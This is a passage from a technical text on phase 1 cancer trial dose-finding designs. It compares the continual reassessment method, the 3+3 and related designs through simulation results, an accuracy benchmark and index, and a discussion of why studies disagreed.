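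The CRM also treated many more patients at the MTD. In scenario 2, about 11 of its 20 patients received that dose, compared with about 3 of 18 under the 3+3. In scenario 4, the numbers were about 9 of 20 and about 3 of 27.

The CRM version that treated patients in threes helps separate two possible causes of the CRM's advantage. In scenarios 1 to 6 it had the same starting dose, group size and median trial size as the 3+3, yet in the first five it found the MTD about twice as often. That gain must come from how the model uses the data. However, in scenario 4 the grouped version treated only 13 percent of its patients at the MTD, against 11 percent for the 3+3. Most of the ordinary CRM's advantage in treating patients at the MTD therefore came from moving up after single patients instead of groups of three.

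Every design did poorly in scenario 6. The true toxicity rates at doses 7 and 8 are 0.24 and 0.28, both close to the target, with dose 7 slightly closer. The CRM mostly chose dose 8, which is scored as an error even though its toxicity risk is only 4 percentage points higher. The CRM's rate of correct selection, 20 percent, is indistinguishable from the 3+3's 19 percent at this number of simulated trials.

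In scenario 7, where the MTD is the second dose, the CRM chose the right dose in 48 percent of trials and the 3+3 in 41 percent, but a median of 6 patients had a DLT under the CRM, compared with 3 under the 3+3. The skeleton underestimated toxicity, so the CRM started at dose 4, where half of all patients would have a DLT. Iasonos and colleagues also tested two versions of the CRM that started at dose 1 and went up after one or two patients at a dose until the first DLT, but both still had a median of 6. Part of the difference is due to trial size. The 3+3 had 3 DLTs in 12 patients, and at that rate 20 patients would have had 5.

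In scenario 8, however, the 3+3 treated 18 patients, nearly as many as the CRM, but had half as many DLTs because it kept more patients at low doses.

Twenty patients were enough to find the dose but not to estimate its toxicity precisely. Iasonos and colleagues also ran the CRM until a 90 percent interval for the DLT rate at the recommended dose lay between 0.10 and 0.35, up to a limit of 30 patients for five doses or 48 for eight. With five doses, between 22 and 34 percent of trials met that condition before reaching the limit. The extra patients improved accuracy by 15 percentage points or more in scenarios 5 and 7, but by 7 or less in the others. In scenario 8, they raised the median number of DLTs from 6 to 12.

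Treating patients one at a time can also take longer. When two or three patients became available each month, the CRM took about five months more than the 3+3 on average, because each patient had to complete a 21-day cycle before the next dose was known. The difference shrank when recruitment was slower. The 3+3 became slower than the CRM in the scenarios with eight doses and a high MTD, because it needed 27 patients. A modified CRM that could treat the next patient while one earlier patient was still under observation saved much of the extra time and was about as accurate.

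### Three curves with a target of 20 percent

A target of 0.25 puts the 3+3 at a disadvantage because it is slightly above the rate that design tends to find. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues removed this disadvantage by setting both the target and the true rate at the MTD to 0.20. They used three toxicity curves, each with a DLT rate of 0.01 at dose 1 and 0.20 at dose 3, the MTD. The curves differ in how steeply toxicity rises around the MTD. At the next dose up, the rate is 0.71 on the logistic curve, 0.42 on the log-logistic curve and 0.34 on the linear curve.

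They ran the CRM with 21 patients on the logistic and linear curves and 24 on the log-logistic curve, while the 3+3's rules determined its trial size. Their CRM gave each patient the dose with the estimated DLT rate closest to but below the target, and could not skip untested doses. They also tested the 5+5, a counting rule with larger cohorts. Investigators treat five patients at a dose and go up if none has a DLT. If one or two do, they treat five more at that dose and go up if no more than two of the ten have a DLT. Otherwise they stop and recommend the dose below. The table shows both counting rules without de-escalation.

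| Curve (true rates at doses 2, 3 and 4) | Design | Mean patients | Correct | Too low | Too high | Treated at MTD | Underdosed | Overdosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (0.04, 0.20, 0.71) | 3+3 | 13.1 | 68% | 30% | 2% | 31% | 50% | 18% |
| | 5+5 | 23.1 | 69% | 31% | 0.1% | 35% | 49% | 16% |
| | CRM | 21 | 76% | 21% | 3% | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| Log-logistic (0.06, 0.20, 0.42) | 3+3 | 14.2 | 49% | 32% | 19% | 29% | 49% | 23% |
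| | 5+5 | 25.5 | 58% | 31% | 11% | 32% | 47% | 21% |
| | CRM | 24 | 74% | 18% | 8% | 42% | 43% | 15% |
| Linear (0.09, 0.20, 0.34) | 3+3 | 14.8 | 37% | 35% | 28% | 26% | 50% | 24% |
| | 5+5 | 26.9 | 45% | 34% | 21% | 29% | 48% | 23% |
| | CRM | 21 | 54% | 24% | 22% | 34% | 50% | 16% |

The CRM is more accurate than the 3+3 by 8, 25 and 17 percentage points on the three curves. Allowing de-escalation changes the 3+3's accuracy only slightly, to 64, 51 and 40 percent. Both designs do well on the logistic curve, because a dose that harms seven patients in ten is easy to distinguish from one that harms two in ten. On the other two curves, the CRM is less likely than the 3+3 to choose a dose that is too high and also less likely to choose one that is too low, so its lead isn't simply the result of choosing higher doses.

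The CRM used about 50 percent more patients than the 3+3, so a fair comparison has to allow for sample size. The 5+5 gives some idea of how much the extra patients helped, because it used slightly more patients than the CRM and was still 7 to 16 percentage points less accurate. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe the 5+5 as matching the model-based designs on the log-logistic and linear curves. That is true of BOIN, which chose the correct dose in 59 and 40 percent of trials respectively, but the CRM was much more accurate than either design.

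The CRM was no faster at getting through harmless doses. When the authors added three lower doses to the logistic curve and started there, they gave the CRM 30 patients instead of 21. Its accuracy stayed at about 75 percent, but the share of its patients who were underdosed rose from 44 to 61 percent because it could not skip any of the added doses.

### Shares and numbers of overdosed patients

Multiplying the share of patients overdosed by the trial size gives roughly two to three and a half people overdosed per trial for both designs. On the logistic curve, the 3+3 overdosed 18 percent of 13 patients, or 2.4 people, and the CRM overdosed 9 percent of 21 patients, or 1.9. The estimates are 3.2 for the 3+3 and 3.5 for the CRM on the log-logistic curve, and 3.5 and 3.4 on the linear curve.

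For the CRM, the multiplication is accurate because every trial has the same planned size. For the 3+3, the result is slightly too low, because the trials that reach the highest doses are also the largest, and an average of percentages weights all trials equally. The escalation formula gives the exact number. On the logistic curve, a trial reaches dose 4 with probability 0.999 × 0.983 × 0.709 = 0.695 and, if it does, treats an average of 3 + 9 × 0.71 × 0.29² = 3.54 patients there. This averages 2.46 patients per trial at dose 4, and the few trials that go on to dose 5 bring the total to 2.5. The table gives this total for each curve, along with the average number of DLTs.

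| Curve | Design | Overdosed, share | Overdosed, people per trial | DLTs per trial | DLTs per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 3+3 | 18% | 2.5 | 2.8 | 21 |
| | CRM | 9% | 1.9 | 3.6 | 17 |
| Log-logistic | 3+3 | 23% | 3.7 | 2.7 | 19 |
| | CRM | 15% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 17 |
| Linear | 3+3 | 24% | 4.1 | 2.8 | 19 |
| | CRM | 16% | 3.4 | 3.3 | 16 |

Which design is safer depends on whether harm is counted per patient or per trial. On all three curves, each patient is less likely to be overdosed under the CRM. Over a whole trial, the CRM overdoses about the same number of patients, or slightly fewer, but causes about one more DLT. The extra DLTs occur because the CRM treats more patients in total, many of them at the MTD, where one patient in five has a DLT by design, and not because of overdosing.

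The larger CRM trials also underdose more patients, with 9 or 10 receiving less than the MTD compared with 6 or 7 under the 3+3, even though the percentage underdosed is equal or lower under the CRM. On the log-logistic curve, the CRM treats about ten more patients than the 3+3, of whom about six receive the MTD and about four receive less.

On each curve, the 5+5 overdoses a slightly smaller percentage of patients than the 3+3 but more people per trial. By the exact method, it overdoses 4.0, 6.1 and 7.1 people per trial, at least 60 percent more than the 3+3 in every case. Comparing only the percentages would therefore make the 5+5 look like the safer counting rule.

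The count per trial also has a weakness, because it leaves out the patients whom a small 3+3 trial never enrolls. In practice some of them would receive the recommended dose in an expansion of the same trial. Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) allowed for this in *Evaluation of Deviation From Planned Cohort Size and Operating Characteristics*, which simulated trials with five doses and up to 30 patients. When a 3+3 trial stopped early, they assigned the remaining patients to the dose it had selected. Liao, Zhou and colleagues (2022) did the same in *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials*.

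When trial sizes were made comparable, the CRM overdosed more patients than the 3+3, reversing the earlier result. Across nine scenarios with a target toxicity rate of 0.30, Park and colleagues found that the 3+3 chose the correct dose in 35 percent of trials and the CRM in about 60 percent. But the share of patients treated above the MTD was 15 percentage points higher with the CRM, or about four or five more people in a trial of 30. The share treated at the MTD was only 4 or 5 points higher, a much smaller improvement than the one in accuracy.

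Part of this reversal comes from the patients added to fill up the trial. The 3+3 usually recommends the MTD or a lower dose, especially when the target is as high as 0.30, so most of these patients count as correctly dosed or underdosed. The CRMs also differed, since Park and colleagues assigned the dose whose estimated DLT rate was closest to the target, above or below, while Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allowed only doses with estimated rates below it. A claim that one design overdoses fewer patients is therefore incomplete without the target, the assignment rule and the number of patients in each trial.

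### Trials of about twelve patients

The CRM would be of little use for rare diseases if it needed more patients than the 3+3 to do better. Spino, Jahnke and colleagues (2016), in *Changing the Paradigm for the Treatment and Development of New Therapies*, tested whether it does for focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a group of rare diseases that scar the kidneys. They considered four doses with a target DLT rate of 30 percent, and counted a fall of more than 30 percent in estimated kidney filtration as a DLT. Their CRM treated one patient at a time and stopped when it had assigned the same dose seven times. They simulated 10,000 trials of each design in each of four scenarios. Bold figures mark the doses with a true DLT rate of 30 percent.

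| True DLT rates in percent | Design | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Mean patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 30, 40, 60 | 3+3 | 50.3% | **34.6%** | 14.6% | 0.6% | 10.1 |
| | CRM | 10.9% | **62.2%** | 24.1% | 2.8% | 12.0 |
| 5, 5, 30, 30 | 3+3 | 5.0% | 48.6% | **26.5%** | **19.9%** | 13.3 |
| | CRM | 6.1% | 21.5% | **46.7%** | **25.7%** | 11.8 |
| 5, 10, 15, 30 | 3+3 | 11.7% | 16.5% | 41.3% | **30.5%** | 14.4 |
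| | CRM | 7.1% | 12.9% | 37.6% | **42.4%** | 11.9 |
| 0, 25, 30, 45 | 3+3 | 39.7% | 30.6% | **25.0%** | 4.6% | 11.3 |
| | CRM | 5.9% | 47.8% | **33.9%** | 12.4% | 12.1 |

The CRM was more accurate in every scenario, by 9 to 28 points, with about 12 patients per trial. In the second and third scenarios it used fewer patients than the 3+3, so extra patients can't explain its greater accuracy there. Its trial size also varied less, with a standard deviation of about 2 patients compared with about 3.5 for the 3+3.

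In the first scenario, half of the 3+3 trials recommended a dose at which no patient would have a DLT, because the escalation rule rejects a dose with a 30 percent DLT rate about half the time. The CRM made this error in 11 percent of trials.

Both designs often missed the target dose in the last scenario, but many of the CRM's errors were small. It often recommended dose 2, whose DLT rate of 0.25 is only 5 percentage points below the target. If doses 2 and 3 both count as acceptable, the CRM succeeded in 82 percent of trials and the 3+3 in 56 percent.

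The CRM also recommended too high a dose more often than the 3+3 did, in 27 percent of trials against 15 percent in the first scenario and in 12 percent against 5 percent in the last. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues used a target DLT rate of 20 percent, and the CRM made that error less often than the 3+3 on two of their three curves and about equally often on the third. The 3+3 tends to settle at doses with a DLT rate near 20 percent, so when the target is raised to 30 percent, its recommendations fall lower relative to the MTD.

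Spino and colleagues do not say which skeleton they used, and twelve patients provide less data to correct a bad one. Their comparison also omits trial duration. Treating twelve patients one at a time takes twelve consecutive observation periods, while a 3+3 trial of the same size takes four.

Chow and Chang (2008), in *Adaptive design methods in clinical trials*, also found that the CRM could use fewer patients. They simulated a logistic toxicity curve with a target of 0.25 and reported the average dose each design recommended. With a true MTD of 150 mg/m², the 3+3 recommended 125 on average after 19.4 patients and 2.9 DLTs, and the CRM recommended 141 after 15.5 patients and 2.5 DLTs. With a true MTD of 100, the 3+3 averaged 87 after 14.9 patients and the CRM averaged 99 after 13.4. Large errors in opposite directions can still produce an average close to the MTD, so these figures are better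 evidence of the 3+3's bias towards low doses than of the CRM's accuracy in any one trial.

### Where the gap is wide and where it is narrow

Much of the variation in these results comes from where the MTD falls among the planned doses. A 3+3 trial that stops escalating too early does not resume, whereas a CRM trial that lowers the dose after an unlucky early DLT can raise it again.

North, Kocher and Sasieni (2019), in *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials*, simulated several designs while planning STARPAC, a trial of a vitamin A derivative with chemotherapy in pancreatic cancer. The trial had five doses and a target of 0.30. One design was a CRM that gives partial weight to patients still under observation. All the designs started at dose 2.

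In one scenario the true rates were 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, so the MTD was one step above the starting dose. The CRM found it in 22 percent of trials and the 3+3 in 23 percent. The CRM averaged 14.5 patients and 4.2 DLTs per trial, while the 3+3 averaged 10.2 patients and 2.6 DLTs, so the 3+3 did equally well with less harm. In another scenario the rates were 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, so the MTD was the top dose. The CRM found it in 64 percent of trials. The 3+3 would find it in at most 17 percent, according to the escalation formula.

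A hybrid that North and colleagues devised for STARPAC did better when the MTD was low. It escalated by rule until the first DLT and then switched to a CRM. It found the MTD in 34 percent of trials in the first of these scenarios and 47 percent in the second. Poor results for one version of the CRM at low MTDs therefore don't apply to every version.

Having few doses to test also limits the CRM's advantage, because the 3+3 has fewer chances to stop too early. *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design* (Hinsley, 2019) found no benefit from the CRM in trials with only three doses.

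The spacing of the true DLT rates also matters, because no design can reliably separate two doses with nearly equal rates. By a standard sample-size calculation, a trial would need roughly 1,900 patients at each dose to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 24 and 28 percent, the rates in the sixth scenario of Iasonos and colleagues, where every design did poorly. In a similar case from North and colleagues, where the MTD was dose 4 and dose 3 had a rate of 25 percent, no design found the MTD in more than about 16 percent of trials. At the other extreme, when the next dose is plainly intolerable, the 3+3 does well too, which is why the CRM's lead on the logistic curve was only 8 points. The CRM gains most from sharing information between doses when the differences in rates are moderate.

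James, Symeonides and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessment of various continual reassessment method models for dose-escalation phase 1 oncology* that those gains also depend on the skeleton. They simulated 1,000 trials on each of eight toxicity curves, four from real drug trials and four theoretical, with the 3+3 and with a CRM using six skeletons. They defined the MTD as the highest dose with a DLT rate of no more than 33 percent. Averaged over the eight curves, the 3+3 was right in 50 percent of trials and the CRM in 54 to 64 percent, depending on the skeleton. The 3+3 recommended too low a dose in 37 percent of trials and too high a dose in 5 percent. The CRM recommended too low a dose in 11 to 19 percent and too high a dose in 14 to 31 percent. A team using the least cautious skeleton would have gained about 5 points of accuracy over the 3+3 but recommended an overly toxic dose six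 times as often.

On two of the eight curves, the CRM did worse than the 3+3 with most skeletons. One curve came from a trial of the drug AZD3514 and had true toxicity rates of 0, 0, 0.17, 0.50 and 1. The 3+3 found the MTD, dose 3, in 65 percent of trials. The CRM found it in about 71 percent with two skeletons, but in 35 to 58 percent with the other four. The 33 percent limit lies almost exactly halfway between the rates at doses 3 and 4, so a modest error in the fitted curve can move the CRM's recommendation up to a dose that harms half of patients. The 3+3 is less prone to this error because its implicit target is low, and it passes a dose with a 50 percent toxicity rate only 17 percent of the time.

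The same low target makes the 3+3 less accurate when the right dose is the next one up. On a curve from a trial of AZD1208, with toxicity rates of 0, 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.67, the MTD was the fourth of five doses. The 3+3 found it in 51 percent of simulated trials, and the CRM found it in 67 to 99 percent, depending on the skeleton. The CRM's average lead in James and colleagues' results would have been larger if they had included more curves like this one, and smaller if they had included more like AZD3514's. Its average lead across new drugs depends on how often each kind of curve occurs, which eight hand-picked curves can't establish.

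## Simulations over many toxicity curves and against the best achievable accuracy

Researchers who choose the toxicity curves for a simulation can unintentionally favor one design, for instance by placing the MTD high or low among the doses tested. Mozgunov, Jaki and Paoletti (2017) point out in *A Benchmark for Dose Finding Studies with Continuous Outcomes* that investigators test most new designs on scenarios they chose themselves, and that they can always find scenarios in which the MTD is easier to identify.

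Statisticians can deal with this in two ways. They can test designs on a large set of randomly generated curves, so that nobody selects the individual cases. They can also calculate how often a design could, at best, find the MTD on a given curve with a given number of patients, and compare each design's accuracy with that figure.

### Generating curves at random

A simple procedure for five doses and a target of 0.30 has three steps.

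1. Pick at random which dose will be the MTD.
2. Draw five random numbers between 0 and 1 and sort them from lowest to highest. These are the true DLT rates.
3. Keep the curve if the rate at the chosen dose is the one nearest 0.30 and the gaps to its neighbours are within set limits. Otherwise draw again.

Suppose the chosen MTD is dose 3 and the draws are 0.55, 0.08, 0.91, 0.31 and 0.17. Sorting them gives a toxicity curve of 0.08, 0.17, 0.31, 0.55 and 0.91. The statistician keeps this curve because dose 3 has the toxicity probability nearest the target.

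The limits on the gaps between neighbouring doses' toxicity rates determine how hard the test is. *A dose-finding design for phase I clinical trials based on Bayesian stochastic approximation* uses 200 random curves with five doses and 200 with six. On each curve, the MTD's rate differs from its neighbours' by 5 to 30 percentage points. For trials of two drugs together, *Two-dimensional calibration-free odds design for phase I drug-combination trials* sets a minimum gap of only 1 point, so some curves may have neighbouring doses that no trial of ordinary size could tell apart.

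Random curves therefore still build in assumptions. Five toxicity probabilities drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 lie about 17 percentage points apart on average, a wider spacing than in many hand-picked scenarios. Giving every dose the same chance of being the MTD also makes the lowest dose correct in a fifth of trials, although investigators usually start well below the dose they expect to recommend. Drawing curves at random prevents anyone from selecting favorable cases, but average performance over these curves may differ from average performance over real drugs.

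Wages, Saleh and Braun (2023), in *Concurrent dose-finding of a novel cancer drug with and without a second agent*, included the 3+3 in a test of this kind. They were planning a trial to find two MTDs among seven doses of a drug, one for the drug alone and one for its combination with an immunotherapy. They simulated 1,000 trials on each of 50 generated curves, with a target of 0.30. The 3+3 and BOIN ran separately for each treatment, while a version of the CRM shared information between the two.

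| Design | Patients | At least one MTD correct | Neither correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 27 on average | 40% | 60% |
| BOIN | up to 40 | 60% | 40% |
| CRM | up to 39 | 64% | 35% |

BOIN's 20-point lead over the 3+3 probably comes partly from its larger trials. It can't come from sharing information between the two treatments, because neither design did so. The CRM did share information, but it was only 4 points ahead of BOIN.

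The 3+3 was not the least accurate design on every curve. On one of six curves that Wages and colleagues reported separately, it found the MTD of the drug alone in 40.5 percent of trials, more often than BOIN (38.9 percent) but less often than the CRM (48.9 percent). On the same curve, though, it stopped early for safety in 44 percent of trials of the drug alone and 60 percent of trials of the combination, even though both treatments had acceptable doses.

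### The nonparametric benchmark

A correct selection rate of 50 percent may be poor on one toxicity curve and close to the best possible on another. To tell these cases apart, O'Quigley, Paoletti and Maccario proposed a benchmark in 2002, which is the accuracy a statistician could achieve by knowing how every patient would react to every dose. The benchmark is called nonparametric because it does not assume a formula for the curve.

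1. Choose the true DLT rates, the target and the number of patients.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each patient. This is the patient's tolerance. The patient would have a DLT at every dose whose true rate is above that number, and at no other dose.
3. For each dose, calculate the share of all the patients who would have a DLT there.
4. Select the dose whose share is nearest the target.
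5. Repeat with new patients several thousand times. The benchmark is the percentage of repetitions that select the true MTD.

The tolerances reproduce the chosen rates. A random number between 0 and 1 has a 30 percent chance of falling below 0.30, so 30 percent of patients would have a DLT at a dose with a 30 percent DLT rate.

*Comprehensive evaluation of CRM, mTPI, and 3+3 relative to a benchmark* (Horton, 2015) illustrates the method with four doses whose true toxicity rates are 0.10, 0.19, 0.30 and 0.39. The table shows the first three patients in that example, with a target rate of 0.20.

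| Patient | Tolerance | Dose 1 (0.10) | Dose 2 (0.19) | Dose 3 (0.30) | Dose 4 (0.39) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.349 | no DLT | no DLT | no DLT | DLT |
| 2 | 0.462 | no DLT | no DLT | no DLT | no DLT |
| 3 | 0.222 | no DLT | no DLT | DLT | DLT |
| Share with a DLT | | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Distance from 0.20 | | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.47 |

The method selects dose 3, but the true MTD is dose 2. Even complete information about three patients is not enough to find the right dose reliably.

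A real trial provides much less information. If these three patients had taken dose 1, the investigators would have seen no DLTs and learned nothing about how the patients would have reacted to doses 2, 3 and 4. *Early Phase Dose‐Finding Designs for CAR‐T Cell Therapies* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to trials of engineered immune cells, calls this the difference between full and partial information. A DLT shows that higher doses would also be toxic for that patient, but not whether a lower dose would have been.

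A design can beat the benchmark on a single curve, so the benchmark is a practical reference rather than an absolute limit. A rule that always recommended dose 2 would be right every time on Horton's curve, and a CRM can also beat the benchmark if its skeleton happens to favor the right dose. This advantage disappears on curves where the MTD is a different dose, so a design is unlikely to beat the benchmark across a varied set of curves.

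### How close the two designs come

The benchmark for a single curve can be calculated without simulation. Let p be the true DLT rate at the MTD, and suppose that s of the n patients would have a DLT there. Each of those s patients would also have a DLT at the dose below, whose rate is p₋, with probability p₋/p. Each of the other n − s would have a DLT at the dose above, whose rate is p₊, with probability (p₊ − p)/(1 − p). For each s, these binomial probabilities give the chance that the MTD's observed share is closer to the target than its neighbours' shares. Averaging over all values of s gives the benchmark. Doses further away matter only when neighbouring doses have equal counts. In the figures below, ties go to the lower dose.

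In the earlier five-dose example, the 3+3 without de-escalation found the MTD in 37 percent of trials, with an average of 13.7 patients. The benchmark for 15 patients is 56 percent, so 44 percent of trials that size would miss the MTD even with complete information. The 3+3 was 19 percentage points below this benchmark. With 30 patients, the benchmark rises to 72 percent.

The same calculation helps explain Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' results on three curves with a target of 0.20. Their 3+3 trials averaged between 13 and 15 patients, so the table compares the 3+3 design with the benchmark for 14 patients.

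| Curve | 3+3 correct | Benchmark, 14 patients | CRM correct | Benchmark, same size as the CRM trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 68% | 78% | 76% (21 patients) | 89% |
| Log-logistic | 49% | 63% | 74% (24 patients) | 79% |
| Linear | 37% | 46% | 54% (21 patients) | 57% |

On the log-logistic and linear curves, the CRM comes within 5 points of the benchmark, so no other design could do much better there without more patients or a lucky guess. On the logistic curve, it falls 13 points short. One likely reason is that this version of the CRM accepted only doses with an estimated toxicity rate below the target, and 21 percent of its trials ended at too low a dose.

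The 3+3's accuracy is 9 to 14 points below the benchmark for trials of its size. The CRM's larger trials raise the achievable accuracy by another 11 to 16 points, so trial size could explain a substantial part of its lead. But extra patients help only if the design uses them well. Even with its larger trials, the 5+5 was less accurate on all three curves than complete information about 14 patients would allow.

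The benchmark can also guide the choice of scenarios. *Improving safety of the continual reassessment method via a modified allocation rule* compares two versions of the CRM on six curves that are equally difficult by the benchmark, each with the MTD at a different dose. If a design does worse on one of them, the cause is more likely to be the position of the MTD than the curve's overall difficulty.

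### Counting how large the errors are

The correct selection rate treats every wrong dose alike. If the target is 0.30, recommending a dose with a 25 percent DLT rate lowers it as much as recommending one with no toxicity at all. The accuracy index, which Horton takes from a 2011 book by Cheung, weights each error by its distance from the target:

A = 1 − K × (ρ₁π₁ + ρ₂π₂ + … + ρ_Kπ_K) / (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K).

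Here K is the number of doses, πₖ is the probability that the trial recommends dose k, and ρₖ is the distance between that dose's true rate and the target. The index is 1 if the trial always recommends a dose exactly on target, 0 if it picks a dose at random, and negative if it does worse than random. Replacing πₖ with the share of patients treated at each dose gives a similar index that measures how well a design treats the patients in the trial.

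Spino and colleagues published the full distribution of recommendations for their trials of about twelve patients, so readers can calculate the index for both designs.

| True DLT rates in percent (target 30) | 3+3 correct | CRM correct | 3+3 index | CRM index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 30, 40, 60 | 35% | 62% | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| 5, 5, 30, 30 | 46% | 72% | −0.07 | 0.45 |
| 5, 10, 15, 30 | 31% | 42% | 0.17 | 0.33 |
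| 0, 25, 30, 45 | 25% | 34% | −0.13 | 0.52 |

In the last scenario, the CRM's lead in correct selections is only 9 points, but the difference in the index is much larger because most of the CRM's errors were small. The 3+3 often recommended the nontoxic dose, and by this measure it does worse than choosing a dose at random. But the index weights errors above and below the target equally, so an investigator who considers a dose 15 points too toxic worse than one 15 points too mild would judge the 3+3 less harshly.

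Horton, at the University of Virginia, used the index and the benchmark to compare the CRM, the 3+3 and the modified toxicity probability interval design (mTPI). Under the mTPI, investigators set a range of acceptable DLT rates around the target. They raise the dose if results at the current dose suggest a rate below that range, repeat it if the rate seems to be within the range, and lower it if the rate seems to be above.

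To get a varied but manageable set of curves, Horton generated 10,000 random curves with eight doses, sorted them by computer into 12 groups of similar shape, and used the average curve of each group. The target toxicity rate was 0.20, close to the rate at the doses the 3+3 tends to select. Trials had three, four, six or eight doses and six patients per dose, or 18 to 48 patients in total, and each comparison used 2,000 simulated trials.

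Horton, Wages and Conaway compared the CRM, the mTPI and BOIN more fully in 2017. The CRM selected the correct dose more often than the two interval designs in most scenarios, and usually had a better accuracy index for the doses patients received. Its advantage grew with the number of doses, as one would expect if the benefit comes from sharing information between doses, because the interval designs choose the next dose from the results at the current one.

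Other studies have found little difference between the CRM and BOIN. *Comparative review of novel model-assisted designs* (Zhou, Murray, Pan and Yuan, 2018) compared the CRM with several interval designs on 10,000 random toxicity curves and found that BOIN performed about as well as the CRM. *Accuracy, safety, and reliability of novel Phase I trial designs* (Zhou, Yuan and Nie, 2018) reached the same conclusion and recommended BOIN because it is simpler to run. Yuan, a coauthor of both papers, is one of BOIN's two developers.

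Zhou and colleagues also tested restrictions that trialists add to model-based designs. The CRM overdosed substantially more patients when it was allowed to skip doses, and its accuracy improved little. Escalation with overdose control and the Bayesian logistic regression model, two related designs that limit the estimated risk of an overdose, were safe but less accurate than the CRM. A model-based design can therefore lose some of its advantage if its safety limits are too strict.

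### Fifteen scenarios and three targets

The comparison by Liao and colleagues shows how much the target affects a design's apparent performance. The team, statisticians and clinicians from three drug companies, tested a hybrid of the mTPI and a fitted toxicity curve against six other designs, including the 3+3 and the CRM. They used five scenarios for each of three targets (0.20, 0.25 and 0.30), with five doses in every scenario. Each design treated patients in threes, up to a maximum of 30, and was simulated 10,000 times per scenario.

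The 3+3 generally found the MTD less often than the other designs. The CRM was the most accurate at a target of 0.20 and in some scenarios at the higher targets. In most scenarios, it was also the least likely to recommend too low a dose. But at targets of 0.25 and 0.30, it had a high risk of recommending too toxic a dose, and Liao and colleagues warn that it may choose such doses aggressively.

A 3+3 without de-escalation finds the MTD in an average of 28 percent of trials in the five scenarios with a target of 0.20, according to the escalation formula. The average is 23 percent for a target of 0.25 and 25 percent for 0.30. Picking one of the five doses at random would be right 20 percent of the time. These scenarios are hard for any design because the toxicity rates of most neighbouring doses differ by only 5 or 10 percentage points. When the true rates are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50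 and the target is 0.30, the benchmark for 30 patients is only 48 percent, and the 3+3 finds the MTD in 22 percent of trials.

One curve, with true rates of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, appears twice with different targets. The MTD is dose 3 for a target of 0.20 and dose 4 for a target of 0.25. The 3+3 makes the same recommendations in both cases, but 31 percent of them are too high at a target of 0.20 and only 15 percent at 0.25, so the design looks more cautious at the higher target.

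Liao and colleagues also simulated four cases in which the true MTD lay between two of the planned doses, as it often does in practice. The average doses recommended by the 3+3 and the Bayesian logistic regression model were furthest from the true MTD, and those recommended by the hybrid and the CRM were closest.

### A counting rule that approaches the CRM

A design can perform well without a model. Liu, Wang and Ji (2019), in *The i3+3 Design for Phase I Clinical Trials*, developed and tested a counting rule that performs about as well as the CRM. Investigators using the i3+3 set a target and an acceptable range around it, such as 0.25 to 0.35. They go up if the observed DLT rate at the current dose is below the range and stay if it is inside. If it is above, they go down, unless one fewer DLT would have put the rate below the range, in which case they stay because the data are too few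 to decide. With two DLTs in six patients, a 3+3 trial stops escalating for good, whereas an i3+3 trial with this range treats more patients at the same dose. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials of up to 30 patients in each of 42 scenarios with six doses, and counted any dose within 5 points of the target as correct. In the first thirteen scenarios, all with a target of 10 percent, the i3+3 and the CRM each chose a correct dose in an average of 70 percent of trials, and the 3+3 in 59 percent. A 10 percent target puts the 3+3 at a disadvantage because its rules tend to lead to a higher rate, but the i3+3 also performed similarly to the CRM across all 42 scenarios. The i3+3 has larger trials than the 3+3, can return to a dose after leaving it, and uses the results at all the doses to choose the MTD at the end. Much of the 3+3's deficit therefore seems to come from its particular rules,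 especially its early and irreversible stop, rather than from using rules instead of a model.

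## Why simulation studies have disagreed

Two simulation studies in the 1990s used the same three toxicity curves and reached opposite conclusions about the CRM. Korn, Midthune and colleagues (1994), in *A comparison of two phase I trial designs*, thought that earlier comparisons had not fully tested the designs as investigators would use them. In their simulations, the CRM treated more patients at very high doses than the standard design did, and its trials took longer. O'Quigley, one of the CRM's inventors, replied in *Another look at two phase I clinical trial designs* (1999). He objected that Korn and colleagues had simulated only a modified version of the CRM, not the one defined in the 1990 paper. He ran the method on the same curves with the same measures, using what he considered a correctly defined model, and found that CRM trials were shorter and safer than standard ones.

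Both results can be correct, because they describe different procedures. Versions of the CRM can also differ in how soon they raise the dose, as in the invented trial used earlier to work through the method's arithmetic. Suppose the trial starts at dose 3, treats one patient at a time and no patient has a DLT. If the statistician puts the average value of *a* into the curve, as the 1990 paper did, the second patient gets dose 4. If the statistician averages the DLT rates instead, the third patient is the first to get dose 4. In a version that starts at dose 1, treats patients in threes and never skips a dose, the tenth patient is the first to get it. A safety result for one of these versions is therefore weak evidence about the other two. Treating patients in threes also takes only a third as many observation periods as treating the same number one at a time.

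The rule against skipping doses matters in practice. *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (Oron and Hoff, 2012) describes a prostate cancer trial from 2004 that ran a CRM without it. The trial had six doses, a target DLT rate of 0.30 and groups of six patients, and it started at dose 3. Nobody in the first group had a DLT, so the investigators went straight to dose 6, where three of four patients had one. They then went down to dose 4, where five of six patients had a DLT, and back to dose 3, where three of six did. In all, 11 of the 22 patients had a DLT. Limiting escalation to one level at a time would have kept the second group off dose 6, although dose 4 also proved too toxic.

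The choice of prior can matter as much. The 1990 paper suggested a simple exponential prior for small trials with no more than six doses. O'Quigley and Conaway note that other researchers used it in different or more complicated trials, where the method's behavior could be "alarming". The label "CRM" therefore does not specify the starting dose, the group size, the limit on steps, the skeleton or the prior, any of which can change the result. Most trialists now restrict how fast the dose can rise, so both sides of the 1990s dispute are a poor guide to the versions they run.

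### Three doses and eighteen patients

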